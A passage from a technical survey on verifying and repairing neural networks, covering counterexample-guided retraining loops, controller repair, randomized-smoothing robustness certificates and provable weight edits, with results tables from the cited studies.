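| Person and animal | 2 to 136 | 43 seconds to 14.3 hours | 0.059 to 0.063 | 0.066 to 0.161 |

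The test loss is the mean squared error on scores scaled from 0 to 1. It hardly changed for the first rule, but this is weak evidence about situations with a child nearby. The rule applies to only about 2% of the data, and three quarters of those examples break it. The average over all situations can therefore stay almost the same even if the scores near children change a lot.

The slowest run for the second rule added 118,480 examples to a training set of 8,840, and the network's loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161. A proof therefore did not show that the network still did its original job well. In most runs, training took far longer than verification, partly because every round restarted from random weights.

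### Whether the loop must end

Zavatteri and colleagues argue from learning theory that their loop ends with high probability, but they leave a firm guarantee for later work. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study the question in general. They write repair as

minimise J(θ) subject to s(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set.

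J measures what the repair should preserve, and can be the training loss or the distance from the original weights. The repair is a robust optimisation problem, whose solution must satisfy a constraint for every member of a set, here an infinite one. The loop replaces it with a series of easier problems, each constrained only on the counterexamples found so far.

If the loop ends, the result is the best possible repair, meaning that the final weights have the smallest J of all weights that satisfy the constraint everywhere. Any weights that satisfy it everywhere also satisfy it at the listed counterexamples, and the final weights have the smallest J of all weights that satisfy it at those points. If retraining finds only a local minimum, the result is the best among nearby weights. This assumes that each retraining reaches a minimum exactly, which ordinary network training does only approximately.

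Whether the loop ends depends on the model and the input set. The first four rows of this table assume that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the point where s is smallest. The first two also need a linear specification.

| Model | Input set | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, or a network without activation functions | bounded, with flat sides | yes |
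| Linear classifier, or a single ReLU or sigmoid unit | box | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | no |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample | any | no |

The positive results hold because a linear function on a set with flat sides reaches its minimum at a corner, and there are finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list, every later repair has to satisfy the constraint there, so it cannot come back as a counterexample, and the loop ends when no new corner is left. A single ReLU or sigmoid unit behaves similarly on a box, because increasing any one input moves the output in only one direction. The number of corners can still be enormous, such as 2⁷⁸⁴ for a box around an MNIST image.

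In a network with hidden layers, the worst point can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change. The corner argument therefore fails, and nobody has found another argument that settles the question for bounded sets. The question therefore remains open for local robustness of neural networks.

Boetius and colleagues give an example in which the loop never ends because the input set is unbounded. In a simplified version, a network with one adjustable number θ has outputs ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real x. Setting θ = −1 satisfies this requirement. But retraining minimizes J, which is the first output and is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so it leads to positive values of θ. At θ = 5, the verifier can return x = 5, where both outputs are zero. Retraining then moves θ to 6, the verifier returns x = 6, and θ and x keep growing forever.

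Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, so the loop may never end, even for a linear model on a bounded set. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, which must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1. The smallest θ that works is 1. Starting from θ = 0, the verifier may return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on toward 1/2. Each repair minimizes J, here the size of θ, so it raises θ just enough to fix the latest point. θ therefore approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. A verifier that returned the worst point, x = 1, would end the loop after one repair.

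The same can happen in the two-input example if each repair makes the margin exactly zero at the latest counterexample. If the counterexamples start at (1.4, 0.5) and converge to (1.45, 0.5), w approaches about 1.526, but it must be below 1.5 for the square.

### Worst counterexamples or fast ones

Boetius and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice. They modified ERAN so that it could stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. They repaired 34 aircraft networks and made an MNIST classifier robust around 50 groups of 25 training images. They also tested networks that help a database find records and a small network that predicts collisions between particles.

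On the aircraft and MNIST networks, using the worst counterexamples often meant fewer rounds, but finding them took so much longer that stopping at the first counterexample was faster overall in most cases. On the two kinds of smaller network, the total times were usually within 30 seconds of each other. The endless sequences from the theory were not an obstacle in practice, and Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends in practice with this kind of verifier.

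Using attacks to find counterexamples gave a larger speed-up. On MNIST, a form of projected gradient descent was used until it found no more, and only then was the verifier called. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Ideally, the verifier would run only once, to supply the proof, but it often found counterexamples the attack had missed, and several more rounds followed. In those cases, relying on the attack alone would have ended the retraining too early.

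The corner result makes the loop unnecessary for simple linear models. The database models in one experiment had a single input, so each requirement needed checking only at the two ends of an interval. Boetius and colleagues put the conditions at both ends directly into a quadratic program. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification with this method, 58% with SpecRepair, and 30% with Ouroboros, another retraining loop. The program finds the best repair whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% could not meet that limit.

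### Repairing controllers

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, study networks that choose actions repeatedly, for example to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A dangerous action may come several steps before a crash, and correcting only the last action would not help because the car would already be going too fast to brake in time.

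The ReachECO method works on controllers that divide the possible situations into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. The verifier computes a set that contains every situation the system can reach. If this set includes an unsafe situation, ReachECO looks for a safe alternative action, going back one step at a time if necessary. It then adds a patch that changes the action only in the chosen cells.

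Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates, returning either a repaired controller that is safe on the modelled system or "unknown". The proof relies on the number of cells, actions and time steps being finite. If the method is allowed to search every action, it also finds a repair whenever there is one that its verifier can confirm.

They compared ReachECO with verify-and-retrain loops on a car-following task. Given the exact set of situations in which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO repaired five controllers in about 2 seconds each and changed 8% of their behaviour. Retraining the same kind of controller also produced proofs, but took about 25 seconds and changed 97%. When the methods were given only the definition of a crash, ReachECO still repaired all five, in about 19 seconds each. STLGym, a retraining method without a verifier, produced no controller that was safe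 in every test.

A classifier handles each input separately, so repairing it doesn't require searching through earlier actions. The guarantee that the process ends could also hold for a classifier that rounds its inputs to finitely many values, but even two brightness levels per pixel would give an MNIST classifier 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs. The ReachECO experiments used systems described by only a few numbers. Retraining can succeed and still change most of a model's behaviour, which is the more useful lesson for classifiers.

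ReachECO also gives an example of a repair prompted by an "unknown" result. One controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. Changing 39 cells made the proof possible. Some of those cells may have contained rare failures that the tests missed, while others may have needed changing only because the verifier's bounds were loose.

### What the final proof covers

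The last "proved" applies only to the final network and the specification used in the loop, and to what follows logically from them. In the two-input example, the repaired network keeps the label A on the whole square at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.6, the label fails at the corner (1.6, 0.4), where the margin is −0.18. The repair also changes labels far from the square. At (2, 0.8), the label changes from B to A. If B was correct, the repair has introduced an error that the proof cannot reveal.

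Retraining can improve a classifier on inputs that the proof doesn't cover. Dreossi and colleagues measured clear gains on counterexamples they had left out of training, but these are test averages and guarantee nothing for any particular new image. Each MNIST repair by Boetius and colleagues comes with a proof for 25 of the 60,000 training images, and they say that specifications of this size are not practically relevant.

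Requirements that the old network met must be proved again for the retrained network. A developer can include them all in the specification, but no program in the SpecRepair comparison solved the aircraft task with five requirements.

A proof also cannot show that the requirement was sensible. All 28 of SpecRepair's proved aircraft repairs stopped a network from rating "clear of conflict" as the worst option, but the analysts in the Reluplex study had decided that this rating was acceptable.

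## Statistical certificates from random noise, from 2019

By 2019 complete verifiers could handle networks of about 100,000 units, but only ones trained in a way that made them easy to verify. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out that no verifier, complete or incomplete, had worked on a network large enough to classify full-size ImageNet photographs. Their method uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each copy and returns the most common class. That class's share of the copies determines how far the input can be moved without changing the result.

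Two other groups had already proved weaker guarantees for the same technique. One of them, Lecuyer and colleagues, had used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with any certified robustness. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

### A classifier defined by a vote

Take any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

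g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Here η is Gaussian noise, a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every coordinate. Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x as class A with probability at least p, and p is above one half. The theorem states that g then returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give R = 0.64.

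The proof looks for the base classifier that would do the most damage. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about f is that A holds at least a share p of the original cloud, so how small could A's share of the shifted cloud be? It is smallest if the other class lies as far as possible in the direction of the shift, because that is where the cloud gains the most copies. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, A's share is

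Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half while ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. At R, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so half the copies lie on each side.

The base classifier could have this flat boundary, so no larger radius follows from p alone, though a particular network may be robust further out. The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or several models run in sequence.

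The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class B:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The shorter formula assumes that B gets all the votes A does not. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that it cannot certify a radius when p_A is at most one half, whereas the full formula still can. If A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%, the full formula gives R = 0.76σ. The shorter formula is easier to use because it needs only one estimated probability.

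### Two rounds of samples

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p, which exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1% of runs.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

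The second round needs fresh copies because the class that won the first round may have done so partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then inflate its estimated share.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. The true probability could still be slightly below 1. If it were p, the chance of 100,000 matching votes would be p raised to the power of 100,000. The lower bound is the value at which this chance equals the permitted error of 0.001:

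p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so R ≈ 3.81σ.

With this number of samples, no input can get a larger radius, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. If 1,000 of the copies disagree, R falls to about 2.29σ. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million matching votes.

### How much noise to add

The ceiling grows in proportion to σ. With 100,000 samples it is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1. But more noise makes images harder to recognise, so f misclassifies more noisy copies and p falls.

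The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an ℓ2 distance of 194, but the certified radius is at most 1.9. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) compares the length of the noise, about σ√d for an input with d coordinates, with a certified radius of at most 4σ. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added.

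The two-input classifier from the first section shows how σ affects the radius. It assigns (1, 1) to class A, and the nearest point of class B is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.474.

| σ | Share of noisy copies labelled A | Radius from the exact share | Typical radius from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 97.1% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 62.4% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
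| 2 | 48.0% | none for A | none for A |

At σ = 0.1, the number of samples limits the radius. At σ = 1, many copies land outside the wedge-shaped region of class A. At σ = 2, most do, so the smoothed classifier assigns (1, 1) to B although the base classifier assigns it to A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports the same pattern, in which certified radii first grow with σ and then shrink as the noise spreads beyond a class's region.

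### Results on ImageNet

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3 they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. A change of ℓ2 length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with Wong and Kolter's certified training on CIFAR-10. With the same small network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They think this is because certified training drives many weights to zero, while the base classifier used in smoothing can use its full capacity.

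The next large gain came from removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise. For each vote, the system adds Gaussian noise to the photograph, the diffusion model estimates the clean photograph in one step, and the classifier labels the estimate. The theorem applies unchanged because the two models together count as the base classifier.

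This method certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5 without any further training. An earlier system with a purpose-built denoiser had reached 33%, and the best specially trained classifiers 57%. Part of the gain came from larger models, with 552 million parameters in the diffusion model and 305 million in the classifier, and from extra images used to train the classifier. Training the denoiser on the full range of noise levels, as is normal for diffusion models, also helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier got 72.3% of denoised images right with a denoiser trained this way, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser had trained only on that noise level.

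At radius 3, the system certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original and sometimes changes the image's class. The usual many-step process made this worse, producing sharper images that looked less like the originals.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to recognise noisy images directly, so that each vote takes one pass. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model. They searched for noise that it removes badly enough to mislead the classifier, then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. This resembles retraining on counterexamples,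 except that each failure comes from an unlucky draw of noise.

| System | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

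The last row has the highest figures, but with only 100 images, 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the lead over Carlini's group at radius 0.5 could easily be chance. The comparison within the study is more informative. The same classifier, fine-tuned on ordinary random noise, certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.

Lei's group claims to beat diffusion-based systems at every radius. The claim holds against their own rerun of Carlini's method, which used a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. Carlini's original system still does better than theirs at radii 0.5 and 1.

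Some papers also report the average certified radius over the test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right about every cat, and because its votes are unanimous, the radius for those images grows with the noise and the number of samples. They also found that training methods that raised the average made classifiers less robust on hard images.

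### One noise level for every input

The figures in one row of the table can come from different noise levels, but a deployed system normally has to use a single level. With σ = 0.25, the system of Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at radius 0.5 and nothing at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 42.0% at radius 1 but only 50.0% at radius 0.5.

Trying to remedy this by choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the proof, because the theorem compares two noise distributions with the same σ, and a nearby input might get a different one. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which an earlier method of this kind returns a false radius.

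*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by certifying the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and another uses that σ to classify the image. If the choice of σ stays the same within one radius and the label within another, the final answer holds within the smaller of the two. Each certificate may fail with probability 0.0005, so the chance that either fails is at most 0.001. Sun, Mao and Vechev also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

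On ImageNet, the system certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at radii 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. In the same tests, Carlini's method with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4%, 34.8% and 0%. Adapting σ therefore helped only at radius 2, where an earlier adaptive method did better, certifying 25.2%.

### What the user has to run

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, so it gives no guarantee if someone deploys the base classifier f instead. Deploying g solves this, and its predictions, which are votes over noisy copies of the input, can use far fewer samples than certification needs. Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds, with 65% accuracy.

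With few copies, the vote is often too close to call, and the program abstains rather than risk returning the wrong class. In the same experiment, it abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly even. If it is, the program will usually abstain, so in practice it is guaranteed only to return the certified class or abstain, apart from a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter certificate for a smaller radius, within which the winning class must keep a clear lead.

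Smoothing is also less useful for repair than a complete verifier. If R is smaller than the required radius, or the program abstains, the result is "unknown". The theorem shows that some classifier with the same votes would fail just beyond R, but it does not provide an input on which the classifier being tested fails.

### The chance of error and the cost of lowering it

The permitted error of 0.001 applies to each certificate, so among 10,000 certified inputs, up to ten radii could be wrong on average. A much smaller permitted error reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 matching votes, lowering the error from 0.001 to one in a million reduces R from about 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to this setting. The permitted error accounts for unlucky sampling but not for rounding errors in the computation.

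The number of samples is a bigger problem because it makes certification slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen's group 110 seconds in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Denoising adds more time. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Carlini's method took almost four minutes per image for 10,000 samples, a variant with several denoising steps and repeated votes took 52 minutes, and their own single network took 6 seconds.

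Fewer samples are often enough. When Lei and colleagues cut the number from 100,000 to 10,000, the certified accuracy of one of their networks fell by at most one percentage point at any radius they tested. The cut also lowers the maximum certifiable radius from 3.81σ to about 3.2σ, but this matters mainly for the largest radii.

Other researchers have tried to predict the radius instead of sampling it for every input. A predicted radius may be too large, so it is not a certificate. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius exceeded the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test examples, depending on the network and the noise level. *RRISE* also trains a model to estimate the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses compute-intensive certificates less often and offers a guarantee that holds on average over inputs. This may suit someone assessing a system's overall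 reliability, but it doesn't cover any particular input.

### Distances other than ℓ2

Most of the deterministic certificates in earlier sections use the ℓ∞ distance. If all d coordinates change by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. A smoothing certificate therefore covers an ℓ∞ set of radius ε only if R exceeds ε√d. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, this threshold is about 0.43 for ε = 2/255 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255.

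This allows a comparison with certified training. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues had 91.2% clean accuracy and certified 65.5% of the images at radius 0.5, which covers ε = 2/255. AD-CERT, one of the best certified training methods, had almost the same certified accuracy (65.08%) but much lower clean accuracy (79.21%). Carlini's classifier was larger and was trained with extra data, but a version without extra data still reached 85.9% clean and 63.8% certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, however, AD-CERT certifies more images (35.84%) than the adaptive system of Sun and colleagues, which certifies 8.83% at radius 1.75.

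On ImageNet, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to changes of only a third of a brightness level in every pixel value.

Another kind of noise would not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise already scales essentially as well with dimension as any other choice, even for ℓ∞. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if noise gives ℓ∞ guarantees for every base classifier, its typical size per pixel must grow at least in proportion to √d, for a fixed ε and a fixed lead in the vote. In high enough dimensions, the noise obscures the image.

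These limits apply to methods that use no information about the base classifier except its votes. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, lists two ways around them. One is to reduce the dimension of the input before adding noise, since natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The other is double sampling, which gathers more information about the base classifier.

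Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can also tolerate more noise. A 224 by 224 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 56 by 56 image. Averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can take four times the σ and still be as easy to recognise. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

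## Editing a trained network with a proof, from 2020

Repair starts from failing inputs, which attacks and complete verifiers provide but smoothing rarely does. From 2020, researchers used these inputs more directly than in the earlier retraining loops, by treating some of the weights as unknowns and solving for a small change that provably corrects the known failures.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give several reasons not to retrain a faulty network. SqueezeNet, a fairly small photograph classifier, takes days or weeks to train. The original training data may be private, secret or lost. Retraining can also change the network in arbitrary ways and add new errors. Fine-tuning on the failures alone is faster and doesn't need the old data, but the network may forget much of what it had learned. Both methods depend on settings such as the learning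 rate, and if an attempt fails, nobody knows whether other settings would have worked. By contrast, a solver can sometimes prove that no suitable change exists.

### Efficacy, generalisation and drawdown

Sotoudeh and Thakur judge a repair on three sets of inputs. Efficacy is the share of the inputs chosen for repair that the repaired network gets right. Generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs that the repair did not use. Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on unrelated inputs.

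The two-input classifier illustrates all three. Its margin for class A is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, and the retraining loop changed the second weight from −2 to −1.4. Both listed counterexamples then got the label A, so efficacy was 100%. The repair also generalised, since it removed every failing point from the square around (1, 1) with ε = 0.5, where such points had filled 1/24 of the area.

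The edit's drawback is that it also changes labels outside the square. At (2, 0.8), for example, the margin goes from −0.1 to 0.62 and the label flips from B to A. At x₁ = 2, every x₂ between about 0.54 and 0.83 changes from B to A, and at x₁ = 3 the affected range runs from 0.71 to 1.17. The changed weight affects the output wherever the second ReLU is on, which is half of the plane.

### The smallest change that a verifier can find

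A smaller change to the weights should disturb less of the network's other behaviour. On this reasoning, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, used a verifier to look for the smallest change that corrects a given list of inputs. Their method reverses the usual roles of inputs and weights:

1. Choose one layer to edit. The earlier layers stay the same, so for each listed input the values that reach this layer are fixed numbers.
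2. Build a new network whose inputs are the unknown weight changes. It computes the edited layer and all the layers after it.
3. Ask a verifier whether any changes of size at most δ give every listed input its required label. What would normally be a counterexample is now the repair.
4. Raise or lower δ and ask again, until the smallest workable δ is known to within a small tolerance.

The new network needs one copy of these layers for each listed input, so the problem quickly becomes too hard as the list grows. The problem is easier if only the output layer may change and δ limits the largest single change (the ℓ∞ norm), because it is then a linear program.

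The choice of norm determines how an edit is spread across the weights. At the two-input classifier's counterexample (1.5, 0.5), the hidden units output 2 and 1, and the margin is −0.5. Four weights connect these units to the two scores. Minimising the sum of the changes (the ℓ1 norm) puts the whole change on one weight that strongly affects the margin, for instance by raising the first unit's weight in the score of A from 1 to 1.25. Minimising the largest change moves all four weights by 1/12 each. Either edit brings the margin to zero, and a slightly larger one makes it positive. Both edits also flip the label at (2, 0.8).

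Goldberger and colleagues tested the method on watermarks. These are secret inputs that a vendor trains its network to answer oddly, so that the vendor can later recognise a copy. Removing a watermark means changing the label the network gives to one given input, which is the same task as correcting an error. Their digit classifier had 150 hidden units, 100 watermarks and an accuracy of 97%. They edited only the output layer.

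| Watermarks removed | Average accuracy, smallest ℓ∞ change | Average accuracy, smallest ℓ1 change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | – |
| 100 | 5% | – |

Every edit changed the answers it was meant to change, but even the smallest weight change that achieved this could greatly alter the network's behaviour. In the ℓ∞ version, changing the answer for a single image lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The ℓ1 version lowered accuracy less on average but was less predictable, and in the worst case one removal cut accuracy to 56%. For one watermark, the ℓ∞ solution altered almost all of the 1,500 output weights by about 0.32, while the ℓ1 solution altered one weight by 35. In one case, removing five watermarks with the ℓ1 version changed the answers to 80 watermarks.

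The guarantee covers only the listed points. To repair a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues ran their method in a loop with a verifier on the aircraft network in which Reluplex had found a real defect. The first two edits changed one weight each, and the third changed two. They stopped the verifier after several days, while it was still checking the third edit. The counterexamples lay far apart, so the defect was probably too widespread for a few point corrections.

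### Searching only the suspicious weights

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, narrowed the search by first guessing which weights are at fault. A weight looks suspicious if the signal passing through it is stronger on failing inputs than on inputs the network gets right. They then used a constraint solver to find small changes to the most suspicious weights that correct the network's output on the failing inputs and keep it correct on the others. They did this separately for each of the ten digits, which gave ten "expert" networks, and combined the experts by voting, by confidence or by merging their weight changes.

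A repair to the last layer must make the correct class score highest. Repairing an earlier layer needs a different target, and Usman and colleagues used activation patterns, which record which units are on and off. In their small example, every input that the network correctly puts in class 0 has one unit off and its neighbour on. A misclassified input has both on. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches the first unit off, and the input moves to class 0. A learning program found this pattern in the data, and the network's designers never proved that it implies class 0, so matching it makes the right label likely but not certain.

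When the last layer is repaired, each expert is guaranteed to be right on the inputs used in its own repair, which often start as only five failing and five correct ones. This guarantee doesn't cover the combined classifier, because the solver never checked the experts together.

The largest gain came on a digit classifier with a planted weakness. Its training data included images with a white square in one corner, which trained it to classify any digit with such a square as a 7. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on images with the square from 10.38% to 55.94%, but lowered accuracy on normal images from 98.63% to 95.52%. The same kind of repair on a colour photograph classifier raised accuracy on marked images by less than four points. For networks without a planted weakness, accuracy rose by at most 0.20 points. Building the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes per expert, and solving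 them took less than a minute. All these gains are somewhat optimistic, because Usman and colleagues report whichever way of combining the experts did best on the test images.

### Separating activation from value

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to edit any single layer with a linear program. This is difficult in an ordinary network because each weight determines both where a ReLU switches on and the value it passes on when it is on. As a weight changes, the output for a fixed input follows a straight line until some ReLU switches, and then the line bends. With many ReLUs, there are too many bends to search.

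Their solution is to keep two copies of the network, which they call channels. The activation channel keeps the old weights forever and decides which units are on. The value channel computes the output, but each of its units follows the on-off decision of its twin in the activation channel. At first the copies are identical, so the pair computes the same function as the original. The repair then edits one layer of the value channel:

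1. For each input to be repaired, calculate how much each output changes per unit of change in each weight of the chosen layer. This relationship is now exactly linear, since no edit can switch a ReLU.
2. Write the required labels as linear inequalities in the unknown weight changes.
3. Solve a linear program for the smallest changes, measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. If it has no solution, no edit of that layer in the two-channel network can meet the requirements.

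This works for a finite list of points, and for smooth units such as the sigmoid as well as ReLUs. For ReLU networks, it also works for whole regions. The original network divides a region into pieces on which it is linear, and edits to the value channel don't move the boundaries of these pieces. The edited network's output is still linear on each piece, so it meets a linear requirement throughout the region if it meets it at the pieces' corners, which are finite in number.

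The line x₁ = x₂ cuts the earlier square around (1, 1), with ε = 0.5, into two triangles. If the repair may change only the weight of x₁ in the second unit, the unit's value becomes c·x₁ − x₂, with c = 1 before the repair. Below the line the unit is on, and the margin is (1 − 2c)·x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5. With c = 0.8, the margin is 0.7, 3.1 and 0.1 at the three corners. Above the line the unit is off, and the margin is at least 0.5. All six corner values are positive, so the label A now holds on the whole square.

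However, the repaired function has a jump, so two almost identical inputs can get noticeably different scores. At (1, 1) the second unit's value is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. An ordinary ReLU would turn this into zero, but here the activation channel determines whether the value passes through. Just below the line x₁ = x₂ the unit passes on −0.2 and the margin is 1.9, while just above the line the unit is off and the margin is 1.5. The jump is harmless here because both margins are positive, but near a decision boundary it could change the label.

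Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three repairs:

- SqueezeNet, cut down to nine classes, got 93.6% of ordinary photographs right but only 18.6% of 752 unaltered photographs that modern networks often misclassify. It took one fox squirrel for a sea lion with 99% confidence. The repair had to correct all 752.
- A digit classifier got 96.5% of normal images right and about 20% of foggy ones. The repair had to give the right label to every image on the straight line from a clear digit to its foggy version, and so for every amount of fog, for 100 digits.
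- The aircraft network that Goldberger's group had tried to repair had to meet the same kind of requirement on ten flat, two-dimensional slices through its five-dimensional input space.

They compared the results with fine-tuning, using two sets of training settings for the image tasks.

| Task | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | provable, best layer | 100% | – | 5.3 points | 8 min |
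| 752 photographs | fine-tuning, two settings | 100% | – | 15.4 and 13.4 points | 82 and 153 min |
| 100 fog lines | provable, second layer | every point on the lines | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 11 min |
| 100 fog lines | provable, third layer | every point on the lines | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18 s |
| 100 fog lines | fine-tuning, two settings | sampled points only | 37.7 and 60.0 points | 31.4 and 3.2 points | 3 and 2 s |
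| 10 aircraft slices | provable, last layer | every point on the slices | 94.7 points | none | 21 s |
| 10 aircraft slices | fine-tuning | not reached | about 96 points | 11.9 points | stopped after 78 min |

On the photographs, the provable repair lost much less accuracy than fine-tuning did. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and report the one with the lowest drawdown, measured on the same 500 or so photographs. The repair ran out of time on one layer, and for two others the solver proved that no repair existed. Trying all ten took just over four hours. Repairing later layers generally lost less accuracy than repairing early ones.

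Results on the foggy digits were more mixed. With good settings, fine-tuning reached much higher accuracy on new foggy images than either provable repair did, and it lost less accuracy on clear images than the edit of the third layer did. With poor settings, it lost 31 points, and one run with 50 lines ended up close to guessing. Someone with time to try several settings may therefore get a better classifier from fine-tuning, but without a proof for the points between the samples.

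The aircraft result's apparent advance over the loop that had run for days is hard to judge because the tasks differ. Goldberger and colleagues wanted the requirement to hold throughout the five-dimensional region, whereas the aircraft repair covered ten two-dimensional slices, which take up none of that region's volume. The repaired network still failed on 290 of 5,466 known counterexamples from other slices. Sotoudeh and Thakur used slices because they could not compute the linear pieces of a network of this size in more than two dimensions. They also had to replace the requirement "one of these two answers" with whichever of the two the old network had scored higher, since a linear program cannot express a choice.

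### Patches that act only near the failure

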